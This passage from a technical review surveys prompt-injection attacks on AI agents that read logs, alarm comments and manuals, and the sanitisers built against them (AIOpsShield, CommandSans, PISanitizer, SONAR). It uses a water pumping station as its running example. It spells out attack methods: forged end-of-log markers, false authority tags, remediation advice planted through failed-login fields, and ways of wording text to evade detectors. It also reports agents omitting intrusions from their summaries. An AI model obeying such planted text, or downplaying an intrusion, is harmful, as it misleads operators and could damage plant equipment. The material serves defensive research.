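These averages understate the risk in every mode, because two of the four attack styles hardly ever worked. One was a blunt order to disregard previous instructions. The other carried a label suggesting base64, but Pandey and Bhujang had not encoded the text, so its failure is weak evidence of how encoded orders like the one in the simulated pump attack would perform. The two that worked were false claims of authority, such as a tag naming a security administrator, and forged structure, such as an imitation end-of-log marker followed by a verdict. For those two styles alone, attack success averaged about 50% in the naive mode, 33% with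 structured prompting, and a little under 25% in each of the other two modes.

The scrubber helped almost only against forged structure, cutting the success rate of those attacks from 75% to 27% on summaries and from 37% to 8% on recommended responses. It did little against false authority. The success rate of those attacks fell from 44% to 35% on summaries, but rose from 15% to 22% on classification and from 11% to 21% on recommended responses. Pandey and Bhujang put the uncertainty on each rate at 7 to 9 points, so the rises may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a general benefit. A likely reason for the difference is that a list can cover the limited number of forms that forged markers take, but not the endless ways to claim authority.

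Pandey and Bhujang publish no figures on how often the scrubber damaged an honest log, so its cost in utility is unknown.

The summary results also make the passive prompt's good results in *LogJack* less reassuring, because Shah counted only commands. An agent that runs no commands can still mislead the person who reads its report. In the naive mode, forged structure corrupted 96% of summaries, mostly by making the model omit or downplay the intrusion. At the pumping station, the morning report could leave out the night's failed logins.

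### Why disguised advice gets through

A keyword list can only contain phrases that somebody expects an attacker to use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for planted instructions using 3,963 such phrases, drawn from earlier research and published attacks. The researchers called the method approximate and checked every match by hand. A planted remedy that cites a procedure number and recommends a higher setpoint would match none of these phrases unless it also contained a crude command. The list would also match a lot of legitimate plant text, since "override" and "bypass" are everyday words for a manual control and a type of valve.

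Trained detectors also miss attacks, even though they learn from examples and can generalise beyond exact phrases. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined why, using a harmlessly worded instruction inside an ordinary document as its test case. On a scale where 1 means certain attack, ProtectAI's detector scored this case 0.070, and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 scored it 0.005 and 0.003.

The detectors failed for different reasons. Prompt-Guard-2 reacted mainly to harmful content, so a politely worded instruction scored near zero even with no surrounding text. ProtectAI's detector reacted to the instruction when neutral filler surrounded it, but coherent text of the same length drove the score towards zero. This fits Shah's finding about log formats. Both weaknesses would help disguised advice at a plant evade detection, because an instruction to raise a setpoint contains no harmful language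 and the surrounding maintenance record is coherent.

Professional vocabulary causes a similar drop in detection. *PARSE* (2026) reports that one injection detector's catch rate was 84 percentage points lower for attacks worded in professional vocabulary than for crude ones. Llama Guard 3 caught none of the professionally worded attacks, but *PARSE* cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because Llama Guard 3 is designed to detect harmful content rather than injections and caught only 11.1% of the crude attacks.

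Plausible text also misleads the models themselves more easily. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on network maintenance tasks that included tickets, procedures, and switch and firewall logs. Without a defence, crude attacks led to an unsafe action in 67.5% of cases, and plausible ones, such as a false approval or an emergency notice, in 97.5%. Marking the text as untrusted data lowered these rates to 8.3% and 28.3%. Results with the marking still varied widely by model, with Llama3.1-8B taking an unsafe action in 1.25% of attacks and Qwen2.5-7B in 48.75%.

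Another defence is to paraphrase the text instead of searching it for attacks. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, Pai (2026) had financial, legal and general documents paraphrased before the agent read them, which reduced the success of professionally worded attacks by 55% to 84%, depending on the model. In a plant, a paraphrase that changed "close the valve, then stop the pump" to "stop the pump and close the valve" could damage equipment, so that risk would have to be measured first.

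### Plant records with the same weakness

Language models already read logs from operational technology. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes an agent that reads device logs from virtual power plants (groups of small generators and batteries run as one) and recommends a response to suspected attacks. The agent must cite specific log entries for every finding. This guards against invented evidence, but a poisoned entry is in the log, so the agent can cite it.

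Access differs between products and sites. The table gives a typical arrangement for four kinds of record that contain free text.

| Record | Who normally writes it | How an attacker's text could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm comments | Operators, when they acknowledge an alarm | A stolen operator session |
| Operator and maintenance notes | Operators, technicians and contractors | A contractor's or office worker's account |
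| Device names and descriptions | Engineers, when they set up the equipment | A compromised laptop or device on the control network |
| Network equipment logs | Switches and firewalls, which copy in parts of the traffic | A failed login or blocked request, without any account |

Network equipment logs are the closest match to the cloud logs in these studies, because they record refused access attempts, which lets a stranger write to them. The other three usually require some access to the plant or its business network, so far fewer people could attack them than could attack a public website, though anyone who has stolen a contractor's password still could.

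Device records may be more exposed than the table suggests. BACnet, a common protocol for heating, ventilation and other building equipment, lacks good authentication. Any device on the network can therefore write values, according to *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026). A BACnet object also has a name and often a description, which an agent would read to learn what a value means. Whether an intruder could change that text depends on the controller. *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (2026) found that a Siemens controller on a test bed offered write services, but cautions that object permissions and the control logic also matter.

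A poisoned description would also last longer than a poisoned log entry. Newer entries soon push a cloud log entry out of view, whereas SCADA software may attach a tag's description to every alarm the tag raises until someone corrects the description.

Many of these fields are short, which leaves little room for an elaborate attack, but an attacker may be able to spread the text over several entries. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, used this method to evade filters that examine each entry separately, and the attack succeeded in 76.4% of cases. A combination of input filtering, a stronger prompt and checks on the output reduced attack success in their tests by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. A plant's filter would need to examine neighbouring entries together, as well as entries from the same source that are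 hours apart.

The planted commands in *LogJack* also had recognisable command-line syntax, and Shah found that checks on the agent's outgoing commands caught some attacks that the input detectors had missed. But a harmful order at the pumping station may be just a number, such as 4.8 metres in place of 4.0, which has no suspicious syntax in the note or in the agent's command.

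## AIOpsShield: replacing untrusted fields in telemetry

AIOpsShield is a sanitiser that removes text according to who could have written it, regardless of the wording. A filter that judges wording has little evidence of an attack when the attacker writes a plausible remedy in ordinary technical language. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues built AIOpsShield and described it in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security 2026). AIOps, short for AI for IT operations, uses agents that monitor websites and other software, diagnose failures, and propose or carry out repairs.

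### How an outsider's error reaches the agent

The attacker in the paper is an ordinary visitor to a website, with no access to its servers and no knowledge of the agent. The visitor only has to cause an error that the site will log. Requesting a page that does not exist usually creates a log entry containing the requested address and a description of the visitor's browser, and the visitor can write anything in either. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which proposes agents that investigate intrusions into cloud systems, argues that a provider should record such strings faithfully. The logging software is therefore working correctly when it passes an attacker's text to the agent.

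Pasquini and colleagues automated the attack. A crawler lists the places where the site accepts input, and a fuzzer sends malformed requests that put the attacker's text in each of those places. On one test site, 120 requests left 29 records containing the text. The burst of errors also sets off an alert that starts the agent, so the attacker can influence both when the agent reads the log and what it finds there.

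The planted text gives a false cause that fits the errors and a harmful remedy that fits the false cause. The agent's task is to find a cause and a remedy, so accepting the text looks like a quick way to finish. The researchers call this form of disguised advice adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that score well without solving the problem.

The researchers tested it on a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site, all from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for such agents. The attacker wanted the agent to install software from a malicious source, return to a version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. The three applications, three goals, two agent designs and two models made 36 combinations, and the researchers ran each five times. An attack succeeded if the agent's proposed remedy matched the attacker's. Another language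 model judged whether the two matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. The table totals the results that Pasquini and colleagues list in an extended version of the paper.

| Application | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 97% |
| Online shop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 92% |
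| Hotel booking | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 82% |
| All three | 86 of 90 | 76 of 90 | 90% |

The hotel site was the hardest to attack because its telemetry recorded only the web addresses of requests. Web addresses replace spaces and much punctuation with codes, so the attacker's sentence reached the agent badly garbled. Four in five attacks still worked, so industrial plants should not rely on a field format that garbles text for protection.

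GPT-4.1 resisted somewhat more often than GPT-4o. Both models are old, and newer ones may resist better, although Tenet's log attack on Claude Code in August 2026 suggests that the method still works. The wording of the attack mattered much more than the model. When the researchers replaced the disguised advice with ten stock injection phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, every attempt failed, even though they had chosen the easiest target and switched off the model's external safeguards. In about half of these runs, the agent recognised an attack and proposed countermeasures. Operators who test an agent only with stock phrases could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is safe.

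Two smaller experiments more closely resemble the pumping station example. In one, 30 failed logins within a minute triggered the alert, and Pasquini and colleagues succeeded in all ten attempts against GPT-4.1. In the other, 11 of 15 attacks succeeded against an agent that inspected the system on a schedule, without any alert, much as the station's agent reviews the night's records each morning.

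Human approval might help less than one would hope, because agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the web server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned. An engineer who has to approve the repair then sees a report that is correct about the local system and wrong only about the cause.

The researchers also ran three injection detectors on every line the agent received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the planted texts. DataSentinel, which its developers trained against simulated adaptive attackers, flagged 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the detectors missed planted texts because these fit the agent's task instead of trying to replace it, and because the detectors learned mainly from ordinary prose, which looks different from a log. *LogJack* found a similar weakness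 with other log texts.

### Finding the fields that outsiders can fill

AIOpsShield relies on three features of IT telemetry. Software builds its log entries from a limited set of patterns, which a defender can list in advance. Each pattern has separate fields, such as a time, an error code and a user name. The text that visitors supply rarely helps explain why a server failed, so the agent can usually do without it.

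Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs the attack's own crawler and fuzzer on the site, replacing the attack text with a harmless unique string called a canary. The defender can add inputs that the crawler missed, since they know the system and can read its source code. AIOpsShield then collects all the logs, measurements and request records and searches them for the canary, including copies with different capitalisation or in base64. Any field that contains the canary could also carry an attacker's text, so AIOpsShield marks it as untrusted. This is a form of taint analysis, an established security method for tracing untrusted data through a program.

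AIOpsShield then creates a template for each kind of entry in which the canary appeared. If the entry has a strict data format, a program can derive the template. For less structured log messages, a language model writes a regular expression, a pattern that software can match against text, and names each field. An attacker's text may contain characters that the canary did not, so the model receives five copies of the entry, each with a different random string in place of the canary, and must write one pattern that matches them all. A program tests each pattern and returns failures to the model with an error message until one works.

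The telemetry at this stage contains no text from real visitors, which reduces the risk of using a language model. The model could still write a bad pattern by accident. Pasquini and colleagues say they cannot guarantee a correct pattern for every input, and they recommend that a person check the templates.

### What the agent sees

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield sits between it and the telemetry. When the agent requests a log, AIOpsShield compares each entry with the templates. If one matches, it replaces every untrusted field with a label and a number. At the pumping station, if someone tried to log in with a sentence addressed to the agent as the user name, the agent would see only a failed login by "User#12". It would still see the time, the type of event and the address the attempt came from.

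AIOpsShield always gives the same text the same label, even in a later run. The agent can then tell forty failed logins under one name from forty under different names, which often distinguishes a forgotten password from an attack. Pandey and Bhujang's keyword scrubber, by contrast, replaced everything it removed with the same marker. AIOpsShield also leaves the stored log unchanged, so an engineer can look up what User#12 typed.

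### Why better wording does not help the attacker

Suppose a log entry consists of a fixed template *t*, trusted values *u* and an outsider's text *v*. AIOpsShield passes on

*s*(*t*, *u*, *v*) = *t*(*u*, *n*(*v*))

where *n*(*v*) is the label and number. If *v* has not occurred before, *n*(*v*) is just a new label, and nothing in it depends on what the text means. The agent receives the same kind of entry whether *v* is a typing error or the most persuasive attack ever written.

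An injection detector's output depends on *v*, so an attacker can keep rewording *v* until the detector misclassifies it. Better training only makes that search longer. No such wording exists for a field that AIOpsShield replaces. In The CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini calls AIOpsShield a "system-like defense rather than an AI defense".

An attacker can still choose which events to trigger and how often. Ten thousand failed login attempts, for example, would fill the log with genuine entries, and an agent with enough authority might respond by disabling the login page, which would lock out the operators too. AIOpsShield cannot prevent this because the events really happened.

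The guarantee also holds only for fields that AIOpsShield has marked, in entries that match a template. An entry that matches no template reaches the agent unchanged. A missed field is worse than a detector's occasional error, because every attack text in that field gets through, including the crudest. A single character can also prevent a match. In one of the paper's examples, the pattern accepts any user name without a line break, so an entry would not match if the login software copied a line break into the log.

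A plant could reverse this default and withhold every entry that matches no template. That would be safer against planted text, but if a software update changed the wording of the alarms, the agent could receive none until somebody revised the templates.

Unlike a detector's errors, gaps in coverage are something the defender can look for before an attacker does. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender knows more than the attacker because it can examine the source code and the finished system. This is convincing for a company that writes its own software. But a utility that bought its SCADA system from a vendor usually has no source code, and might know little more about the system's logging than an attacker who bought the same product.

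### Attacks blocked, tasks solved and costs

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel site. The researchers then repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded.

Before the test, AIOpsShield had found the untrusted fields with the same crawler and fuzzer that the attack used, so any field the attack could fill was likely already on its list. The test shows that replacement works for listed fields, but it gives little idea of how many unlisted fields a patient attacker with different tools might find.

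To check whether AIOpsShield affected normal performance, the researchers gave an agent running GPT-4.1 twelve tasks from AIOpsLab, three times each, with no attack. The agent solved the task in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling agents over long tasks, cites this work as blocking the attacks "without hurting normal performance".

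The evidence that AIOpsShield does not harm the agent's performance is thin. The agent failed five of the twelve tasks every time, with or without AIOpsShield, so those tasks could not have revealed any harm. All twelve tasks involved one of two kinds of configuration fault, a wrong network port or a missing database user. A program that crashes whenever a visitor types a certain character would have been a harder test, because AIOpsShield would have hidden the character from the agent.

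The paper gives no figures for delay or running cost. Matching patterns should normally take a tiny fraction of a second, though a carelessly written regular expression can run for minutes on certain texts. AIOpsShield could therefore probably keep up with a flood of alarms, unlike the language-model detector that Koutidis and colleagues tested. The larger burden is likely to be labour, since somebody has to check the templates and repeat the setup whenever an update changes what the software logs.

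Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that AIOpsShield may fail on telemetry with no regular structure. It also does not stop an attacker who poisons another source the agent reads or adds a malicious tool to the agent's toolset. They recommend additional defences against such attackers. In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini also advises restricting what the agent can do and having a person confirm any high-stakes operation.

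### The method at the pumping station

The researchers tested this method only on web applications, so the rest of this account, which uses it to clean the pumping station's telemetry, is an inference.

The setup should run on a test copy of the SCADA software, because malformed requests can crash old controllers. An engineer would enter the canary on the login page, in an alarm comment, in a maintenance note and in every other field that people can fill in, then search for it in everything the agent's tools return. This shows where text entered by people can end up, but the plant must still decide whose text to distrust. That is fairly clear on a website, where visitors are the outsiders. At a plant, an attacker may well be using a contractor's stolen password, so the plant would have to treat notes from its own contractors, and perhaps its operators, as untrusted.

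The cleaner would then handle each field according to its type. A PLC stores a level reading in a numeric register, a small piece of memory with a fixed format. The register can't hold a sentence, so the cleaner can pass the value on after checking that it is a number within the sensor's range. It should flag a number outside the range rather than delete it, because the reservoir might really be overflowing. Many alarms arrive as codes, which the cleaner can look up in a list that the plant's engineers have written. The agent then reads the engineers' description instead of any text that came with the alarm.

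Free text is either labelled, as on the website, or quarantined. When a comment is quarantined, the agent receives only a notice that it exists, and the operator on duty receives the comment itself.

| Field | What arrives | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Level register | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Alarm code | 17 | "Pump stopped, motor overload", from the engineers' list |
| User name in a failed login | A sentence telling the agent to change the setpoint | User#12 |
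| Maintenance note | Advice to raise the setpoint by two metres | Note#3, with the text held for the operator |

Both attacks in the table would fail, and the cleaner does not have to check whether the level sensor really reads two metres too high.

The method does not work for the vendor's manual, because a manual is all free text and replacing the untrusted part would leave the agent with only a label.

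### When the operator's note holds the diagnosis

Suppose the pump stops on overload three times in one night. The operator hears the bearing grinding and writes this in the alarm comment, with a warning not to restart the pump. The agent receives three overload codes, some motor current readings and "Comment#8" in place of the comment. An overload has many possible causes, including debris that clears by itself, so the agent might reasonably recommend a restart, which could wreck the pump. No attacker is involved here, and the agent would have done better with the raw text.

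AIOpsShield's third assumption, that the removed text has little diagnostic value, fails in a plant. Unlike a website visitor, an operator writing an alarm comment is trying to explain a fault, and may have seen or heard something that no sensor measures. The results on AIOpsLab therefore can't be used to estimate how much removing operators' notes would harm diagnosis in a plant. That would require comparing the agent's diagnoses with and without the notes on real maintenance histories.

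The comment form could avoid some of this loss by offering a fixed list of observations, such as "bearing noise", "leak" and "do not restart", which the cleaner would handle like alarm codes. An attacker with a stolen session could still choose a false entry, but could not write a new one. The engineers would have to consider what each entry could do if it were false. "Level sensor reads high" would be dangerous to offer to an agent that can raise the setpoint. A false "do not restart" would be less dangerous, although it would eventually leave the town short of water.

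Some observations won't match anything on the list. For these, the agent could report that a comment is waiting and make no changes to the equipment concerned until a person has read it. An attacker could then delay the agent by leaving such comments. At this station the delay would do little harm, because the PLC keeps the reservoir at four metres without the agent.

### If the attacker can change tag names, templates or readings

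The agent needs to know what each value measures, so the cleaner would have to let tag names and descriptions through. Normally only engineers write them, but an attacker who had taken over the engineering workstation could put disguised advice in a description, and a cleaner that trusted these fields would pass it to the agent. The plant could instead supply names and descriptions from an approved copy and raise an alarm when the live version differs. That would also catch an attacker who swapped the names of two tanks, which might make the agent send one tank's setpoint to the other even though neither name contains an order.

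Anyone who can edit the templates can mark an untrusted field as trusted, and access to the list of alarm descriptions lets an attacker insert text that the agent will read whenever the alarm occurs. Pasquini and colleagues do not consider tampering with the setup a realistic threat, because an attacker able to do it would already control the application. That is less certain in a plant, where the sanitiser might run on a business server while the PLC is behind several protected network boundaries. The template file would then be an easier target than the PLC, and it needs the same protection as the PLC's program.

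False readings would pass through the cleaner too. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives an illustrative case from programming, in which an attacker falsifies the records of which software libraries have worked. The agent then recommends a malicious library without reading any planted instructions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, proposes checking whether different kinds of telemetry agree within a margin set on clean data, but cautions that correlated sensors can agree and still be wrong. If the pumping station's agent reads both the level gauge and the flow meter from the historian, an attacker who can rewrite the historian can make them agree.

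## CommandSans, PISanitizer and SONAR: sanitisers built on language models

A vendor's manual has no separate fields for AIOpsShield to replace, so a sanitiser for manuals has to choose what to remove based on the wording. Three recent designs use language models to do this. CommandSans deletes orders addressed to an AI system, PISanitizer deletes the words that a model would follow, and SONAR deletes sentences that conflict with the user's request. The three often delete the same text from an email or a news article, but they differ on a maintenance procedure, where nearly every line is a legitimate order.

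### CommandSans: orders addressed to an AI system

An injection detector has to separate malicious instructions from harmless ones. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the rule that a tool's output should contain no instructions to the agent at all. A sanitiser can then delete every such instruction without judging its intent. Instructions addressed to people stay in the text.

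CommandSans works on tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. It deletes the tokens it labels as part of an instruction to an AI and passes on the rest. The labelling model is a retrained XLM-RoBERTa with 279 million parameters, far smaller than the models that run agents. Because it outputs only labels, an attacker cannot make it carry out a task, although it can still mislabel tokens.

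The researchers trained CommandSans on 4,000 ordinary texts, half of them examples of tool use and half questions and instructions with answers. GPT-4 marked the parts addressed to an AI assistant. The researchers checked 100 samples from each labelling run and found mistakes in fewer than 5%. In their example, an email asks a man called John to send in an application and pay a fee, then tells his email assistant to forward his bank statements. Only the instruction to the assistant is marked. They trained an extended version on more than 5,000 further texts, most of them artificial tool outputs with attack text inserted, and on copies with stray characters and web formatting added.

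Das and colleagues measured both versions on five benchmarks:

- AgentDojo simulates office work, banking, travel booking and team chat, with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases.
- BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables, news articles and answers about code.
- Agent Security Bench covers ten fields, from online shopping to autonomous driving, with simulated tools.
- InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which a tool's reply contains an order to do harm or steal data.
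- SEP places a question inside a text and checks whether the model answers it instead of treating it as data.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | With CommandSans | With the extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 34.7% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| BIPIA | GPT-4o | 57.1% | 13.8% | 26.5% |
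| Agent Security Bench | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 1.3% (estimate) | 0% (estimate) |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4 | 46.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| SEP | GPT-4o | 68.3% | 8.8% | 5.7% |

The paper's main claim, a 7- to 19-fold fall in attack success on frontier models, comes from the extended version's results on AgentDojo. Those results probably overstate the model's effectiveness, because the researchers compared training variants on tool outputs from AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench during development, and one of the two examples in GPT-4's labelling instructions is an AgentDojo-style attack. The other three benchmarks are a more independent test, and the results are uneven. With the first version, 29% of InjecAgent attacks still succeeded. The extended version did worse than the first on BIPIA, where attacks hidden in tables succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 11% for the first version. This matters for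 plant agents because they read many tables.

The Agent Security Bench figures also measure different things: attacks that worked when there was no defence, and cases in which some of the planted text remained after CommandSans ran.

Deleting orders does seem to be better than deleting attacks. For comparison, the researchers trained a similar model to find malicious text instead of instructions. It lowered GPT-4o's attack success on AgentDojo only from 34.7% to 21.9%, and on BIPIA it made almost no difference. (It also learned from different texts, so the change of target may not explain the whole gap.)

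The effect on utility is less clear. Without attacks, GPT-4o solved 69% of the AgentDojo tasks with no defence and 74% with CommandSans, a gain that is presumably due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% to 68%, or eleven fewer tasks out of 97, but recovered to 74% with the extended version. Das and colleagues see no significant loss. The eleven-task drop may also be partly due to chance, but an operator would want to know before relying on CommandSans. Blocking was far worse. GPT-4o solved 7% of the tasks with an injection detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged something.

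Das and colleagues describe CommandSans as fast but publish no timings. They acknowledge that it is weaker on structured data, and that in BIPIA's code tasks it removed the instruction but left the malicious code in the text. They also found that an attacker can get past it by rewording an instruction as a compliance rule.

### PISanitizer: words that a model would obey

Most defences try to stop a model from following planted instructions. PISanitizer instead gives the untrusted text to a separate model, tells that model to do whatever the text says, and measures which words influence it. Geng and colleagues argue that the better a planted instruction is at making a model obey, the easier it is to detect with this method.

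The measurement uses attention. Whenever a language model produces a token, it calculates how much weight to give each earlier token. It does this in many layers, and each layer has several heads that calculate their own weights. PISanitizer has its model, Llama-3.1-8B, produce a single token of its answer and then reads off the weights. If *a*(*k*, *l*, *h*) is the weight that head *h* in layer *l* gives to token *k* of the text, and each layer has *H* heads, the token's score is

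*s*(*k*) = max over *l* of (1/*H*) Σ *a*(*k*, *l*, *h*)

where the sum runs over the heads. It is the average within each layer, and then the highest of those averages. The maximum matters because many layers carry little information about which instruction the model is following, and averaging over all of them would dilute the signal.

An instruction usually runs over many neighbouring tokens, so PISanitizer smooths the scores along the text. It then finds the peaks, ignores any below 0.005, and groups those fewer than ten tokens apart. It deletes the group containing the highest score if that score is above 0.01. It repeats the process until it finds nothing more to delete, but at most five times.

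The main test used the same six collections of long texts on which Geng and colleagues tested undefended models. The attack combined several common tricks, usually to make the model give a false answer. Llama-3.1-8B also served as the model under attack. PISanitizer reduced the average attack success rate across the six collections from 74% to below 1%. With no attack, it deleted less than one token per text on average, and scores on the real tasks stayed the same.

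When the input contained an attack, the sanitiser removed about 90% of the planted tokens. About a fifth of the text it deleted was legitimate, presumably from next to the attack. Losing that text had no noticeable effect on summaries of several news stories, but the code completion score dropped from 0.42 to 0.37.

Cleaning took about 1.8 seconds for a text of several thousand tokens on an H100, an expensive data-centre graphics processor.

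Geng and colleagues report two limits of PISanitizer. It has no effect on a planted statement that contains no instruction, such as a sentence recommending a malicious software library as the best one. It also cannot tell a harmful instruction from a useful one. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attack, it lowered the agent's task success from 82% to 71%. In 11 of the 13 cases where cleaning made a difference, PISanitizer had removed an instruction that the task needed, such as a request to pay a bill by transfer to a given bank account. Under attack, PISanitizer was clearly worth using, since it cut attack success from 48% to 3% and raised the agent's task success from 40% to 67%.

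This is the closest any of the three papers comes to a test on procedural text, and the result is discouraging for a plant, because a manual consists almost entirely of instructions while AgentDojo's documents contain them only occasionally. CommandSans should have left in the request to pay the bill, since the bill is addressed to a person, and GPT-4o solved no fewer tasks with CommandSans in place. But the agents in the two studies solved 69% and 82% of tasks without a defence, so the set-ups differed and the comparison is only suggestive.

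*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, a related design that also uses attention to locate planted tokens. It takes the attention weights from the agent's own model while that model answers and passes them to a trained detector. This requires access to that model's internals, so it would not work for a utility that rents a closed model. PISanitizer needs such access only to its own cleaning model.

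### SONAR: sentences that conflict with the request

SONAR, from May 2026, is the newest of the three and the only one that takes the user's request into account. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*. It uses a natural language inference model, which decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. Such models are small (SONAR's default has 184 million parameters) and, like the one in CommandSans, they only classify.

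For two sentences *u* and *v*, the model gives a probability *p*ₑ that *u* supports *v* and a probability *p*꜀ that it contradicts it. SONAR combines them into one number between −1 and 1:

align(*u*, *v*) = *p*ₑ(*u*, *v*) − *p*꜀(*u*, *v*)

It splits the untrusted text into sentences and compares each sentence *S* with the trusted request *I* in both directions. The first value is *a* = align(*I*, *S*), and the second is *c* = *p*꜀(*S*, *I*), the probability that the sentence contradicts the request. If the request is to summarise a document, a fact in the document neither supports nor contradicts it, so both values are close to zero. An order to forget the summary and do something else lowers *a* and raises *c*. The suspicion score is

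*q* = *Z*(*c*) + *Z*(−*a*)

where *Z* is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the average for that text. SONAR therefore has no fixed limit for contradiction. A mildly contradictory sentence stands out in a technical manual where nothing else contradicts the request at all.

Sentences whose *q* is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average become seeds, the starting points for deletion. Two further rules matter for plant documents. Any sentence that the model rates at least 50% likely to be an instruction or command also becomes a seed, whether or not it conflicts with the request. If no sentence qualifies, the one with the highest score becomes a seed, so a clean text of two or more sentences always loses at least one.

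SONAR expands from each seed by adding neighbouring sentences whose *a* is more than half a standard deviation below the average, then deletes everything from the first to the last sentence of the resulting stretch. It also builds a relation graph that links two neighbouring sentences if one supports the other strongly enough. Their alignment must be at least half a standard deviation above the average between sentences, and never below 0.05. SONAR also deletes a sentence one or two links away from a seed if the average strength of the path passes a slightly lower threshold. This catches sentences that are harmless alone but belong to the attack, such as one announcing a response. Finally, SONAR cuts text that follows a false sign that the task is finished. It then joins the remaining sentences in their original order, or restores the least suspicious sentence if none remain.

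Much of the method's protection comes from the spreading. With the seeds alone, attacks telling the model to disregard its instructions succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the complete method.

Datta and colleagues ran their main test of SONAR on 208 writing tasks from AlpacaFarm, with four styles of attack and five open models. The attacks were designed to make the model print a particular word. Without a defence, they succeeded between 33% and 98% of the time, depending on the style and the model. With SONAR, the success rate was at most 2.4% for any combination of style and model. On four of BIPIA's tasks, the average success rate fell from 43.5% to 4.75%. Most of that remainder came from program code, where 15% of attacks still worked. The researchers left out BIPIA's table task because it did not fit their set-up.

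When there was no attack, SONAR lowered the models' scores on their real tasks by about four points on average. Two of the smaller models also did much worse on these tasks after SONAR had removed an attack than they did on clean text. Qwen2.5-7B's score, for instance, fell from 90% to between 60% and 63%. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that leftover fragments can lead a model to treat its task as already finished. They also note that SONAR deletes too much from text that is not written in sentences, such as code, and alarm lists are not written in sentences either.

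SONAR's best feature is its speed. On a high-end consumer graphics card, it took 0.04 seconds to process a clean text and 0.33 seconds for the slowest style of attack. But the texts were very short, with the clean ones averaging 2.2 sentences, so these tests are a poor guide to how long SONAR would take on a manual or how it would change the text.

### Asking a language model to delete the orders

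A much simpler approach is to ask a capable language model to find and delete any planted instructions in the text. PromptArmor, a published defence, does this. Geng et al. and Datta et al. both compared their methods with it.

PromptArmor did poorly on long texts. With GPT-4o as the cleaner, it reduced average attack success across Geng and colleagues' six collections only from 74% to 56%. It helped much more on the short AlpacaFarm texts, where an eight-billion-parameter cleaner reduced attack success on Llama-3-8B from between 66% and 87% to between 13% and 58%, depending on the attack style. Both sets of results come from researchers promoting a rival method, and Geng and colleagues had to write their own version of PromptArmor because none was public. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one would probably find more injections.

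The cleaner also follows instructions, and a better model would not remove this underlying weakness. Das and colleagues showed this with their own labelling set-up. They gave GPT-4 an email in which one sentence told any program searching for instructions to skip a marked part, and GPT-4 returned the email unchanged, with the order to the agent still inside. They therefore trained a model that can only label.

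Some sanitisers write out a new copy of the text, so they could change a pressure limit in a plant manual, and people would be unlikely to suspect the security software. DataFilter is a language model trained to rewrite text this way. In Geng and colleagues' test of finding the right paragraph among thirty, it lowered the score from 100% to 33% with no attack present. CommandSans, PISanitizer and SONAR only delete text, so any pressure limit they leave in keeps its original digits.

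### One seal change, cleaned three ways

Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on a maintenance procedure. The following is a rough analysis, based on their published rules, of what each would do.

The pump at the pumping station needs a new seal, and an operator asks the agent to write tonight's work order from the vendor's manual. An attacker has added two lines to the manual. One is an open instruction to the AI assistant to raise the reservoir setpoint to six metres. The other is disguised as advice to the technician to raise the setpoint by two metres after every seal change.

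| Line in the manual | CommandSans | PISanitizer | SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The seal lasts about 8,000 hours. | Keep | Keep | Probably keep |
| 2. Stop the pump and lock its power switch off. | Probably keep | May delete | Delete |
| 3. Close the valves on both sides of the pump. | Probably keep | May delete | Delete |
| 4. Do not open the casing until the gauge reads zero. | Probably keep | May delete | Delete |
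| 5. Fit the new seal and close the casing. | Probably keep | May delete | Delete |
| 6. *Open instruction to the AI assistant* | Delete | Probably delete | Delete |
| 7. *Disguised advice to the technician* | Probably keep | May delete | Delete |
| 8. Open the valves, remove the lock, start the pump. | May delete | May delete | Delete |

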